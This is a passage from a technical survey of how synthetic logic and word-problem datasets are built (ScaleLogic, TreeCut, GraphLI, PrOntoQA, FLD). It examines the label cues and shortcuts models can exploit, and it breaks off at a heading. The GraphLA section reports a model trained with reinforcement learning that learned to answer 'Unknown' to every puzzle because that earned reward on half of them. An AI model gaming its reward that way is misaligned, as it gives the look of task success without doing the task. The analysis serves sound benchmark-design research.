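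In the new version, the program makes a negative example first and converts it into a positive if it needs one. It draws seven letters, say A to G, and links the first six in a chain of rules from A → B to E → F, with "A → F" as the query. It then picks one rule at random, replaces either its left or its right letter with G, and shuffles the rules. If the chosen rule is C → D, the possibilities are as follows.

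| Broken rule | Rules before shuffling | Negative query | Positive query |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → G | A → B, B → C, C → G, D → E, E → F | A → F | A → G |
| G → D | A → B, B → C, G → D, D → E, E → F | A → F | A → C |

Converting a negative example into a positive one keeps the rules and changes only the last letter of the query. The appendix describes only one conversion, ending the query with the extra letter, G. That is correct for the upper row. In the lower row nothing leads to G, so "A → G" would still be negative, and the query has to end with C, the last letter before the break. One of Maltoni and Ferrara's positive examples follows this pattern, so the appendix probably omits a case that their program handles.

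The new design also puts the extra letter in positive examples, which almost eliminates the counting cue. Without written steps, even a larger transformer with ten times as much training data memorised its training set and stayed close to chance on new problems. A two-layer model that learned to write out the chain reached about 100% accuracy.

A smaller cue remains in the procedure as printed. If the break removes A from the first rule or F from the last, that letter occurs in the negative query but in none of the rules. This happens in one in five negatives and in no positives. A classifier that answers "no" when a query letter is missing from the rules, and "yes" otherwise, would score 60%. Breaking only the middle three rules would remove this cue. The label-only models show no sign of using it, but a designer could not have relied on that in advance.

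### Scoring matched examples together

Matching also allows a stricter score. Román Jaimes made small edits to SNLI premises that changed the correct label, left the hypothesis unchanged, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right. A model that ignores the premise scores zero because it gives both versions the same answer.

The same scoring would work well for four-tuples. A one-sided model never gets all four problems right, and neither does a model that adds a score for A to a score for B. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16. A rule based on shared vocabulary could still pass, as it does in the first Rex example.

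### Solver time and unusual problems

Matched examples can take a lot of computation to produce. Selsam and colleagues' generator calls the solver for every clause it adds, or almost 200 times for a pair with 40 variables. The time per call rises steeply with the size of the formula. *Neural heuristics for SAT solving* (2020) reports that MiniSat took 0.007 seconds on formulas from this generator with 30 variables, 0.137 seconds with 110 and 3.406 seconds with 150. At 3.406 seconds each, checking a million formulas once would take one processor about 39 days.

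First-order logic, which has rules about "every" and "some", is harder still, because no procedure can decide entailment in every case. Rawson and Reger therefore abandoned random search for these problems. They built valid problems by applying rules of proof, and invalid ones by corrupting one rule so that any formula could "entail" any other. Their network scored 98.3%, but they don't claim that the data are free of systematic bias, and this procedure has no equivalent of the 50% guarantee.

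The matching conditions also select unusual problems. Four-tuples exclude contradictory premises and queries that are true in every situation, though both are standard cases in logic. In each of Selsam and colleagues' formulas, changing a single literal can switch the answer between satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Practical problems often contain many redundant premises, and changing one may not affect the answer.

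Evans and colleagues tested whether training on four-tuples carries over to more natural problems. They took entailments from logic textbooks and altered the queries to make negatives, for 100 problems in all. PossibleWorldNet got 96% of these right and the transformer got 46.9%. The bag-of-words model scored 56%, which is within the range of chance for so few problems. On another set, with negatives made by the same kind of alteration but 20 to 26 letters per formula, PossibleWorldNet scored 73.4% and Rawson and Reger's network scored 89.2%. In both sets the original and altered queries share a premise, so a premise-only model can't beat 50%. But each query occurs with only one label, so a query-only model could in principle learn to recognise the altered ones.

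## Negatives made by removing or altering a premise

Another way to make a negative example is to take a problem with a known proof and break the proof. Deleting "Every dax is a wug" from the Rex problem leaves this:

> Rex is a dax. Every wug is a fep. Query: Rex is a fep.

With that premise removed, nothing connects daxes to feps, so the query doesn't follow. This method is easy because the program that built the proof already has a record of which premises it needs. Generators that build the proof first, such as Morishita and colleagues', often make their "unknown" problems this way. But deleting a premise leaves traces that a model could use to guess the label, and changes that hide one trace tend to expose another.

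### Hiding the gap

The most obvious trace is that the negative is one sentence shorter. The program can pad it with an irrelevant rule, such as "Every dax is a blick". Both problems then have three premises, but the negative contains a condition that no other premise supplies. "Every wug is a fep" applies only to wugs, and no fact or rule makes anything a wug. Every condition in the positive is supplied, so a model could answer "unknown" whenever it finds an unsupplied condition anywhere in the text, without considering the query.

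To remove that cue, the program can add dead-end rules, whose conditions nothing supplies, to the positives too.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Rex is a dax. | Rex is a dax. |
| Rules | Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep. Every zorp is a lorp. | Every dax is a blick. Every blick is a lorp. Every wug is a fep. |
| Query | Rex is a fep | Rex is a fep |
| Unsupplied condition | zorp | wug |

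Each problem now has one fact, three rules, five predicates and one unsupplied condition, so the only useful clue left is whether that condition lies on the way to the query. To check this, a model has to find the rule that concludes "fep", look for whatever supplies its condition, "wug", and continue until it reaches either a fact or the unsupplied condition. This is backward chaining, a standard way to search for a proof, so a model that does it is reasoning.

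In this negative, however, the gap is only one step from the query. A model that always stopped after one step would get both problems right. The program therefore has to vary the position of the gap.

### Several proof trees in one problem

ScaleLogic, the generator that Wang and colleagues built for reinforcement learning, puts intact and broken proofs into the same problem. It works as follows:

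1. Draw several conclusions, four by default, and build a proof tree of the same depth backwards from each.
2. Leave one tree intact. In each of the others, choose one premise uniformly at random and damage it.
3. Add up to five distractor rules.
4. Replace the predicates with random strings, then shuffle the premises and the candidate conclusions.

The model has to pick the one candidate that still follows. With two candidates instead of four, a problem could look like this before shuffling:

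| Candidate | Premises |
|---|---|
| Rex is a fep | Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep. |
| Rex is a blick | Rex is a lorp. ~~Every lorp is a zorp.~~ Every zorp is a blick. |

This format removes many cues because the number of rules, the number of facts and the presence of a gap are properties of the whole problem, so they can't favour one candidate over another. Only a difference between the candidates' trees can reveal the answer.

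In the versions of the logic without "not", the program always damages a tree by deleting the premise. Where "not" is available, it deletes the premise half the time and otherwise flips the polarity of one statement inside it, so "Rex is a lorp" might become "Rex is not a lorp". To keep "not" from marking the damaged trees, the program has already negated about half of the statements at random, changing each one everywhere it occurs.

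The uniform choice of premise matters because a fixed choice would create a shortcut. If the program always deleted the starting fact, a problem built from simple chains would contain only one fact, and following the rules forward from it would lead straight to the answer. If it always deleted the last rule, a model would only need to check whether that rule was present.

Because each conclusion has only one proof, removing or altering any premise in that proof makes the conclusion unprovable. Keeping the proof unique takes extra work when the logic includes "or". For example, the rule "Every pet is a cat or a dog" does not prove that a particular pet is a cat. The program has to rule out "dog" with another premise, or add a rule so that "dog" leads to the same conclusion as "cat".

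The distractors must not create new proofs either, so at least one side of each distractor rule consists entirely of new predicates. "Every wug is a mip" is allowed because nothing further follows from being a mip. "Every mip is a blick" is also allowed because nothing is known to be a mip. "Every wug is a blick" is not allowed because it would make both candidates provable.

A problem passed the check with the solver Z3 only if its premises entailed the intended answer and none of the other candidates.

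### A gap that one lookup finds

Some of the damage is still easy to spot. Take the simplest version of ScaleLogic, in which every proof is a chain of "if-then" rules. A chain of depth D has one fact and D rules, so D + 1 premises. The program deletes each with equal probability, which means that it deletes the rule that concludes the candidate with probability

1 / (D + 1)

The candidate's predicate is new, so the deleted rule was the only premise that mentioned it. If that rule is "Every zorp is a blick", a model can reject "Rex is a blick" just by checking whether "blick" appears in the remaining premises. The correct candidate always passes this check.

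Suppose a model rejects every candidate that the premises never mention and guesses among the rest. If K of the three damaged candidates survive the lookup, it guesses right with probability 1/(K + 1). Averaging over K gives

accuracy = [1 − (1/(D + 1))⁴] / [4D/(D + 1)]

| Depth D | Chance that a damaged candidate fails the lookup | Accuracy of lookup and guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 46.9% |
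| 2 | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 31.2% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 28.1% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 26.6% |

Blind guessing scores 25%, so the cue helps substantially on shallow problems and almost not at all on deep ones. Wang and colleagues train on a mixture of chain depths, from 1 up to some maximum. The smallest maximum in their main experiments is 16, and the lookup would average about 30% on that mixture.

These figures ignore the distractors, which weaken the cue only slightly. A rule such as "Every mip is a blick" would mention the orphaned candidate, but there are at most five distractors, and a problem of depth 16 has dozens of predicates they could attach to. The program also caps the total number of rules at four times the maximum depth. At depth 16, the original chains already reach the cap, so the program can add only as many distractors as there are deleted rules.

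Flipping a premise's polarity leaves a similar artefact. If the program changes "Every zorp is a blick" to "No zorp is a blick", the word "blick" appears only in a negated premise, so a single lookup is again enough to identify the negative example.

A designer could always leave the last rule intact, but a two-step search would still find some of the gaps. More generally, if the gap is equally likely to be at any step, a model that traces each candidate only halfway back will reject about half of the damaged ones. The depth of a ScaleLogic problem, which is the length of the correct proof, is therefore usually greater than the number of steps a model needs to eliminate a wrong candidate.

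Wang and colleagues report no partial-input baseline. Their argument against shortcuts relies on the design, which uses random words, random damage and random order. A classifier given only the candidates would probably score at chance, since their words are random. A more informative test would give a classifier the candidates and only the premises that mention them, and report its score at each depth.

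### What the trained models learned

The evidence about the models is better than the evidence about the data. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, until it got 90% of problems right, a score too high for the lookup to explain.

They also examined the reasoning of one trained model, in the version of the logic with all the operators and depths up to 8. It answered correctly in 1,768 of 2,000 attempts. A theorem prover checked every definite statement in those answers, and 94.6% followed from the premises. In 89.4% of the correct answers, the earlier statements entailed the final one. Some of the rest skipped steps or used valid arguments to eliminate the other candidates, so at most about a tenth of the correct answers lacked proper support. This is good evidence that the model mostly found proofs, even though its training rewarded only the final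 answer.

Training at the greatest depth also raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%. The same training method with rewards unrelated to correctness produced no gain. These results make it less likely that the model learned only quirks of the generator.

Poor transfer, on the other hand, doesn't show that a model uses shortcuts. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate correct proofs, scored 97.3% on new ScaleLogic problems, and 98.2% of its statements were valid, but its average on the eight benchmarks fell to 24.1%. It had apparently learned to write these proofs and lost much of its general ability.

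Even within ScaleLogic, models trained at the greatest depths fell to chance accuracy on problems about three times as deep as their training problems.

### Missing prices and missing sentences

Deleting a fact to make a word problem unanswerable leaves a length cue, because the problem becomes shorter. *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) generates puzzles about food prices. In one, the price of a burger is given, the prices of scrambled eggs and pies are each related to it, and the price of a sandwich is related to that of scrambled eggs. The solver must find the price of the sandwich. To make the puzzle unanswerable, the program deletes the sentence relating eggs to burgers.

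The algorithm never deletes the sentence that mentions the queried food, so it avoids the lookup cue in ScaleLogic. But it doesn't replace the sentence it deletes. An answerable puzzle has exactly as many statements as foods (four of each in this example), while an unanswerable one has one fewer statement than foods. Comparing the two numbers gives the label even if the puzzles vary in size.

This resembles a legitimate argument because a system with fewer equations than unknowns can't determine every unknown, but it may still determine the one in question. After the deletion, for example, the price of a pie can still be worked out from the price of a burger. The count predicts the label only because the program always deletes a statement needed to price the queried food. Deleting statements from irrelevant branches of the answerable puzzles would remove the cue, as dead-end rules do in the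 Rex problem.

Ouyang prompted existing models without training them on the puzzles, so they had little chance to learn this cue. GPT-4o solved 84% of the deepest answerable puzzles but recognised only 39% of the corresponding unanswerable ones, and made up a price for the rest. When the queried food was eight steps from the starting point, GPT-4o gave an unfounded answer over 60% of the time if the gap was three to six steps from the query, but less than half the time if it was one, two or seven steps away. Gaps near either end of a chain seem easier to notice, which is another reason to report results by position. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

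### Training models to answer "unknown"

The cue matters more when models train on such data. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) wanted models to answer only if the premises determine an answer, and otherwise to abstain. For their dataset GraphLA, they adapted Ouyang's method, again deleting one statement to make a puzzle unanswerable. Every puzzle in their main experiment has 15 foods, so an answerable puzzle should have 15 statements and an unanswerable one 14. The two examples they print fit this pattern.

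In the first test, which involved no training, two of three small Qwen models did poorly on unanswerable puzzles of every size. The third, Qwen3-1.7B, recognised some small puzzles as unanswerable but did much worse as the puzzles grew. The table shows the percentage of correct answers Qwen3-1.7B gave on the harder puzzles of the main experiment.

| Training | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
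| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 99.7 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with a worked solution in every batch of attempts (ANCHOR) | 99.3 | 99.3 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to answer "Unknown" every time. This answer is correct for half of the puzzles, so it brought rewards that the model could rarely get by calculating prices. Liu and colleagues were right to report the two halves separately, because an overall accuracy of 50% would not have shown that the model gave every puzzle the same answer.

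Liu and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, produced a model that does well on both halves. To answer the solvable puzzles, the model must calculate the exact price, which it can't get by counting statements. Its score on the unanswerable half is harder to interpret, because it may have traced the path and found the gap, or it may have noticed that there were only 14 statements. Liu and colleagues do not test which. A simple test would be to delete an irrelevant statement from answerable puzzles and see whether the model starts to answer "Unknown".

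Some evidence suggests that negatives of this kind teach a narrow skill. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on problems with missing premises from three sources, using the same amount of data from each. They tested it on 274 problems checked by human experts, with a score that gives most credit for asking for the missing information and least for silently inventing it. The model scored 22.8 before this training, 15.4 after training on TreeCut-style problems, 47.4 after training on another set of unanswerable problems, and 51.7 after training on their own set. A sentence-count cue could partly explain the low TreeCut score, but so could the narrow range of topics and wording in the TreeCut problems.

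Tong and colleagues use a wider range of edits. Besides deleting a number or a relationship, their program can replace a relationship with a vague one, make it unclear what a phrase refers to, or narrow a condition so that it no longer covers the case in question. These other edits can keep the sentence in place, which avoids the simplest length cue. The models they tested generally handled narrowed conditions less well than missing numbers.

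Leaving out negatives altogether also hurts performance. Training Qwen3-8B only on answerable problems lowered its score from 22.8 to 8.7. Adding more negatives raised the score but eventually hurt ordinary problem solving. In a smaller experiment, increasing the share of negatives from 10% to 50% raised the missing-premise score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 92.5% to 82.1%.

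### A second proof

Deleting a premise from one proof makes a query unprovable only if there is no other proof. Suppose the Rex problem also contains the fact "Rex is a wug". After the program deletes "Every dax is a wug", the query still follows:

- wug(Rex), ∀x (wug(x) → fep(x)) ⊢ fep(Rex)

If the conclusion can still be proved after a premise is deleted, the label "unknown" is wrong, and a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong. The risk is serious in data with many overlapping rules. Some ProofWriter questions have thousands of proofs, and a single deletion may leave many of them intact.

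*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) counts a problem as having a missing premise only if the deleted premise was essential for a unique answer, which the designer still has to check. ScaleLogic avoids the problem of alternative proofs by giving every conclusion only one, but this makes its problems unusually tidy, since different lines of argument rarely meet.

Solvers cannot read word problems, so some researchers ask a language model whether an altered problem can still be solved. The program in *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) deletes a random sentence that contains a number, then runs this check. If the model judges the problem solvable, the program marks the sentence as redundant. Otherwise it keeps the altered problem as a negative. Such checks make errors. Tong and colleagues compared their automatic filter with expert judgements on 556 problems and found a precision of 94.4%,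 so about one in 18 of the problems it accepted as unanswerable could be answered.

### "Unknown" and "false"

Altering a premise can have a different logical effect from deleting it. The table shows what happens to "Rex is a fep" after various changes to the original three premises.

| Change | Status of "Rex is a fep" |
|---|---|
| Delete "Every dax is a wug" | unknown |
| "Rex is a dax" becomes "Rex is not a dax" | unknown |
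| "Every dax is a wug" becomes "No dax is a wug" | unknown |
| "Every wug is a fep" becomes "No wug is a fep" | disproved |

The premises in the second row don't prove that Rex is not a fep, because Rex could be a fep for some other reason. Only the last change lets the premises prove the opposite of the query.

The difference between unknown and disproved candidates doesn't matter in ScaleLogic, where the task is to find the statement that follows from the premises. Both are wrong answers, and the Z3 check confirms only that the premises don't entail them. Anyone reusing the data with three labels would also need to check whether the premises entail a candidate's negation.

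It does matter in GraphLI, the second dataset from Liu and colleagues. Its problems are about students' activities, and a typical premise links two of them, for instance that if Paul left his homework behind, Rachel went to a tutorial. The program makes negatives in three ways:

- removing a premise
- making a "false premise", by negating a premise, changing one of its variables or altering its structure, for example by swapping "and" and "or"
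- making a "false conclusion", by negating the conclusion, changing one of its variables or reversing an implication

It then checks that the altered premises and conclusion no longer form a valid inference, which guards against negatives that can still be proved. But after listing the premises, the prompt asks "Can we draw a conclusion about the truth of" the query, and the expected answer for every negative is "No". If the program has negated a provable conclusion, "No" is the wrong answer to this question. The premises about Rex show that "Rex is not a fep" is false, so a model that reasons correctly would answer "Yes" and be marked wrong. Asking "Do the premises prove this statement?" would fix the problem.

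With training, models can still learn how the labels are used in practice. The best result on GraphLI was 94.0%, from a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained first on easier problems and then with ANCHOR. Before training, the three models scored between 33% and 49%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. These scores are harder to interpret because some of the errors may reflect the wording. In earlier tests, the smallest model had also often failed to give its answer in the required format.

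The term "false premise" can also mislead. In GraphLI, it means a premise that differs from the original but that the model is still supposed to accept. Recognising untrue information is a separate skill. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a question about total earnings that omits the price. If the question mentions only that the seller was born in Ohio, a model replies that the total can't be determined. If the question includes an invented price of $3, the model uses it and answers $42. Accepting the price may be reasonable when a question begins "Given that", and a logic benchmark requires it. Skill at finding gaps in such problems is therefore weak evidence that a model will question a wrong premise elsewhere.

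### Letting a solver decide

Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, objects to this whole approach. A generator that builds proofs cannot directly produce a query that is neither proved nor disproved. It needs a special procedure for these "neutral" examples, and that procedure biases the sample. The missing sentences in TreeCut and the missing last rules in ScaleLogic are examples of the artefacts such a procedure can leave.

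Sileo also argues that building proofs can exaggerate how hard the positives are, because some logical steps undo others. For instance, one step can combine two statements with "and", and the next can separate them again, which makes the proof longer without making the conclusion harder to reach. In ProofWriter, he found problems with a stated depth of five in which the query directly contained a premise.

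His alternative is to write the problem first and let a solver label it. A grammar produces 1 to 32 premises and a query, and the theorem prover Vampire applies the same test to every problem:

- "entailment" if the premises and the negated query can't all be true together
- "contradiction" if the premises and the query can't all be true together
- "neutral" otherwise

The program does not break a proof to make a negative, so there is no gap to hide, and if the query can be proved another way, the example is labelled "entailment". It also requires every symbol in the query to appear in the premises, so the lookup that works in ScaleLogic does not work here.

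Correct labels don't make the two classes look alike, however. Evans and colleagues made this point about sampling formulas and then testing entailment, and the SimpleLogic experiments found strong cues in problems labelled by the same kind of procedure. Sileo's own method is further evidence. Neutral problems outnumbered the others by about ten to one, so he had to discard most of them. To keep the harder ones, he trained a classifier only on how often each logical operator occurs, then threw out the neutral problems it identified most confidently. This filter is useful only if operator counts carry information about the label. It weakens one set of cues, but he doesn't report how well a classifier can do on the filtered data, or test other features such as the number of premises.

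Sileo also compared how well the datasets prepare a model for FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. A small DeBERTa model scored 64.4% after training on his dataset, 59.9% after training on Morishita and colleagues' data and 55.1% after RuleTaker. His grammar is richer than theirs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of solver labelling. In a better test, he applied his generation method to the grammar of an older dataset, LogicNLI. Accuracy on FOLIO rose from 50.5% to 57.4%, but the gains on three other benchmarks were between 0.2 and 1.5 points. These are averages of two runs, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

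The two approaches may complement each other. A larger DeBERTa model trained on both his data and Morishita and colleagues' scored 78.2% on FOLIO, compared with 63.4% and 60.9% when trained on each alone. The combined set was also larger, which could explain part of the gain. The model trained on it did worse on two broader benchmarks than the one trained on his data alone.

A later generator, described in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (Quesnel and Sileo, 2025), starts with premises that prove a mathematical theorem and randomly adds, removes or replaces several of them. It then labels the problem by using the solver Vampire to check whether the altered premises still prove the theorem. Some edited problems stay positive, because the edits did not break the original proof or another proof remained, so a model cannot infer the label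 just from detecting an edit. The labels are reliable as long as Vampire finishes within its time limit.

The mix of edits can still be a cue to the label. Removing a premise may destroy a proof but adding one never does, so the negatives will probably have fewer premises on average than the positives. The program could correct this by adding one irrelevant premise for each one it removes, or by comparing only problems with equal numbers of premises.

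## Distractor facts and derivations

Some cues come from a premise that is too easy to find, and a designer can hide these by adding irrelevant premises. PrOntoQA is an example. In its original form, each problem describes a chain of 3 to 10 concepts and gives many of them a property. The program places an individual on the chain, moves up a set number of steps and asks about the statement it reaches. A short problem of this kind looks like this:

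> Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is hot. Query: Rex is hot.

The answer is "true". If the last rule were "No wug is hot", the answer would be "false". Only one rule mentions "hot", so a model can find that rule, check whether it is negated, and ignore the rest.

Saparov and He, who introduced the benchmark in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, predicted the labels of such problems almost perfectly. That alone doesn't prove that it used the cue, because the problems might have been easy. But with the cue hidden, its accuracy fell to about chance on five-step problems whose rules were listed in the reverse of the order needed for the proof. The model therefore probably relied heavily on the cue, at least on longer problems.

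To hide the shortcut, the program inserts one sentence, such as "No zorp is hot", at a random position to give a new concept the opposite property. A model now has to determine whether the rule about wugs or the rule about zorps applies to Rex.

A model can still choose the correct rule without following the chain. The concept in the distractor rule has no connection to the others, so it appears in only one sentence. In one of the printed problems, the competing rules are "Every dumpus is not hot" and "Every yumpus is hot". Dumpuses appear in two other rules and yumpuses in none. Every concept on the real chain is linked to at least one other, so a model would always be right if it chose the rule whose subject also appears elsewhere. InstructGPT's failures on long problems suggest that it didn't use this shortcut, but a model trained on thousands of examples could learn it.

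A stronger fix would give the zorps their own chain of similar length, starting with another individual: "Max is a lorp. Every lorp is a zorp." Word counts would no longer distinguish the two rules, and a model would have to determine which chain Rex is on.

InstructGPT's mistakes mostly involved premises connected to the proof. On five-step problems with invented concepts, about 93% of its steps were valid. When a proof failed, the first step off the correct path was most often valid but unhelpful. In the dumpus problem, for example, it correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, then used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead of the rule about heat. It followed that chain to the end, invented a rule to keep going, and concluded that Alex is feisty.

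### Where a distractor joins the proof

Some distractors are harder to dismiss than others, depending on where they join the proof. The table shows distractors for the usual Rex problem, in which every dax is a wug, every wug is a fep, and the query is "Rex is a fep".

| Connection to the proof | Example | How a model can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| none | Every zorp is a lorp. | check that its words have no link to the query |
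| leads out of the proof | Every wug is a mip. | find that nothing useful follows from "mip" |
| leads into the proof | Every mip is a fep. | find that nothing makes Rex a mip |
| rival derivation | Every wug is a blick. Every blick is a lorp. | follow the branch and compare its end with the query |

A model can remove disjoint distractors (the top row) without drawing any inferences. It starts with the query's predicate, "fep", and keeps every premise that contains it. It then keeps every premise that shares a predicate with one it has kept, and repeats this until it finds no more. It keeps "Every wug is a fep", then "Every dax is a wug", then "Rex is a dax", but never "Every zorp is a lorp".

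A model can safely drop disjoint distractors as long as they don't contradict one another, for the same reason that a premise in Evans and colleagues' four-tuples can't entail a query if the two share no letters. The model is then left with the original problem and any cues it contained.

This method doesn't remove a distractor that shares one predicate with the proof, such as "Every wug is a mip". Because of the shared predicate, a model has to consider which way the rule leads. Most of ScaleLogic's distractor rules are of this type.

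Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models with disjoint distractors. Each problem has a four-step chain and between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules, each with its own pair of random symbols. Each symbol in the chain appears twice, counting the starting fact and the question, while a distractor's symbols normally appear once, so counting how often each symbol appears is enough to find the chain.

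Most models stayed at or near 100% with up to 32 distractors, and several were still perfect at 128. The lowest score was 65%, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with 64 distractors. Each setting had only 20 problems, so one error lowers a score by five percentage points.

These scores are weak evidence of reasoning because the correct answer is always "True", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their labels need balancing. In a separate test with contradictory premises, they counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models usually answered "True" and scored almost zero.

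### Rival chains in reading comprehension

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) use complete rival derivations as distractors. They start with reading-comprehension questions that require two to four linked facts, and replace the real answers with invented ones so that models can't rely on memory. For each step of the correct chain, a language model then writes one rival chain that branches off at that step.

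A question might ask who founded the company that distributed a film. One distractor chain might lead from the film to the company that advertised it, and then to that company's chair. Another might lead from the film to the correct distributor, and then to the person who later bought that company. Both chains end with a person, so a model can't succeed by picking the only person in the text. Both also connect to the film, so checking for words shared with the question doesn't rule them out. The model has to check that each link is the relation the question asks about.

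The rivals lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 50.9% to 47.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 24.8% to 19.3% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing real facts with invented ones had lowered it more, by 8.2 and 10.2 points. The size of the effect on Gemini is uncertain because its score in the main results is 44.3% in what appears to be the same setting, which would make the drop from the rivals 6.6 points instead of 3.1.

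Yun and colleagues also report lower scores on longer questions. GPT-4o fell from 43.8% with two steps to 31.9% with four. But longer questions also have more distractors by design. A rival needs new text for every step from the point where it branches off, so a question with N steps can have up to

N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2

distractor paragraphs. That is 3 for two steps and 10 for four. The decline could come from the longer chain, the additional distractors or both.

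### The FLD corpus

Morishita and colleagues' corpus, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), combines several kinds of distractor. Its proofs use the axioms of first-order logic, a small set of basic steps. One step is to derive F from "F and G". Another is to assume F, derive G from it, and conclude "if F, then G". By Gödel's completeness theorem, combinations of these steps can reproduce every valid rule of first-order logic. For example, we can derive "if F, then H" from "if F, then G" and "if G, then H" by assuming F, deriving G and then H, and dropping the assumption.

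The program starts with one randomly chosen step. To make the proof deeper, it uses the current conclusion as a premise of another step. To add branches, it picks a leaf and attaches a step that proves it. It then fills each position with a formula of up to three simple statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and translates the result into English. Up to about 20 distractors come from a random mixture of three methods:

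- Changing the logical form of a premise. "If A and B, then C" might become "if not A, and B, then C".
- Replacing one word in a finished sentence with another of the same grammatical type. In the printed example, "If it is not the fact that a sun rises" becomes "If it is not the lion that a sun rises".
- Building a second proof tree with no bearing on the query and adding its leaves. A model that starts there can take several valid steps towards an irrelevant conclusion.

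Morishita and colleagues added distractors because systems that collect facts for a model to reason about often retrieve irrelevant ones, and ordinary text gives models little practice at ignoring them.

To measure the benefit, they trained the language model T5 on 30,000 problems with or without distractors, then gave it 300 problems of the type used in the test. The table shows how often it produced both the right label and a correct proof, with the percentage of right labels in brackets.

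| Main training | Test without distractors | Test with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.9 (77.7) | 31.0 (72.1) |
| without distractors | 76.4 (95.8) | 56.7 (83.1) |
| with distractors | 75.2 (93.4) | 66.8 (88.3) |

Training with distractors raised proof accuracy by 10.1 points on the harder test and lowered it by 1.2 points on the easier one. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 10-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Label accuracy rose about half as much, so an evaluation of labels alone would have missed part of the benefit.

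### Near misses in the 2024 corpus

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, describe a successor called FLD×2. In their preliminary tests, language models often derived H from F and "if F and G, then H", even though G was missing. They therefore made distractors by weakening premises. "F and G" becomes F alone, and "if F, then H" becomes "if F and G, then H". For the Rex problem, this method could add "Every dax that is also a blick is a wug", which looks useful, but nothing in the problem implies that Rex is a blick.

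FLD×2 also has a larger vocabulary, more varied wording and about 50 deduction rules instead of 13. The two corpora were compared by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 problems from each and testing it on 31 other benchmarks. The tests excluded synthetic logic corpora because models trained on such data often overfit to its surface cues.

| Training | Logic benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
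| none | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| FLD | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| FLD×2 without distractors | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| FLD×2 | 52.2 | 52.0 |

Removing the distractors lowered both averages more than removing any other tested feature, but most of the improvement in logic remained. The comparison with FLD gives little evidence that the new type of distractor in particular helps, since all the changes together added 0.6 points on logic and 0.1 overall.

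### Hiding a cue and adding noise

These experiments test whether models cope with irrelevant material. Testing whether distractors hide the label requires a separate experiment. Distractors must make positive and negative examples more alike to hide a cue, and a classifier that relies on the cue should then do no better than chance. A researcher can test resistance to noise by adding distractors that don't change a problem's answer and measuring how far accuracy falls. PrOntoQA's extra sentence hides a cue but adds hardly any noise. The 128 rules in Islam and colleagues' benchmark add a lot of noise, but they can't hide the label because it is the same for every example.

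Varying the number of distractors at random can hide a difference in length quite well. Suppose all proved problems have the same number of premises, unknown ones have one fewer, and the two labels are equally common. If the program then adds between 0 and 20 distractors, with each number equally likely, the two distributions of length overlap except for 1/21 of each. The best rule based on length alone now has an accuracy of

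1/2 + 1/42 ≈ 52.4%

If the program deletes three premises instead of one, this rises to 57.1%. Varying the number of distractors therefore works best when the original difference is small.

Other cues can survive the addition of distractors, and FLD's results suggest that some did. On a version with proofs of up to eight steps and up to about 20 distractors, a T5 model trained on only 300 problems produced no correct proofs at depths 4 to 8 but still got 70 to 77% of the labels right. Random guessing would get 33% right among all three labels, or 50% between "proved" and "disproved". The proof score is strict, so some attempts may have been partly right, but the problems probably contained cues to the labels that the distractors didn't hide. At depth 8, a model trained on 30,000 of these problems got only 45% of the labels right, perhaps because it had learned to answer "unknown" when it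 couldn't find a proof.

When adding distractors lowers a model's score, the model may have been using a cue that the distractors hide, or the extra text may have confused it. Comparing two similar distractors, only one of which hides the cue, can separate these explanations. In the PrOntoQA example, "No zorp is hot" hides the cue, while "No zorp is heavy" leaves it in place. If accuracy falls only when the first sentence is added, the model was probably using the cue.

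*Lost in the Noise* provides evidence only about resistance to noise. It takes 11 existing benchmarks and adds irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages that resemble the question, without changing the correct answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with irrelevant documents and to 48.0 with misleading passages. The largest fall was 80.6%, for a small distilled DeepSeek model given misleading passages.

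That last figure exaggerates the typical effect because the averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and the model scored 0.8% on one tool-use task. The arithmetic mean of its 11 scores still falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%.

Training on noisy examples doesn't always help. Teaching Qwen3-4B to imitate answers to noisy questions lowered its average score on the look-alike test from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning raised it to 31.5, and to 33.4 with an extra reward for identifying the useful information. The drop from imitation contrasts with the gains from FLD, where the training and test problems were much more alike.

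### Accidental proofs

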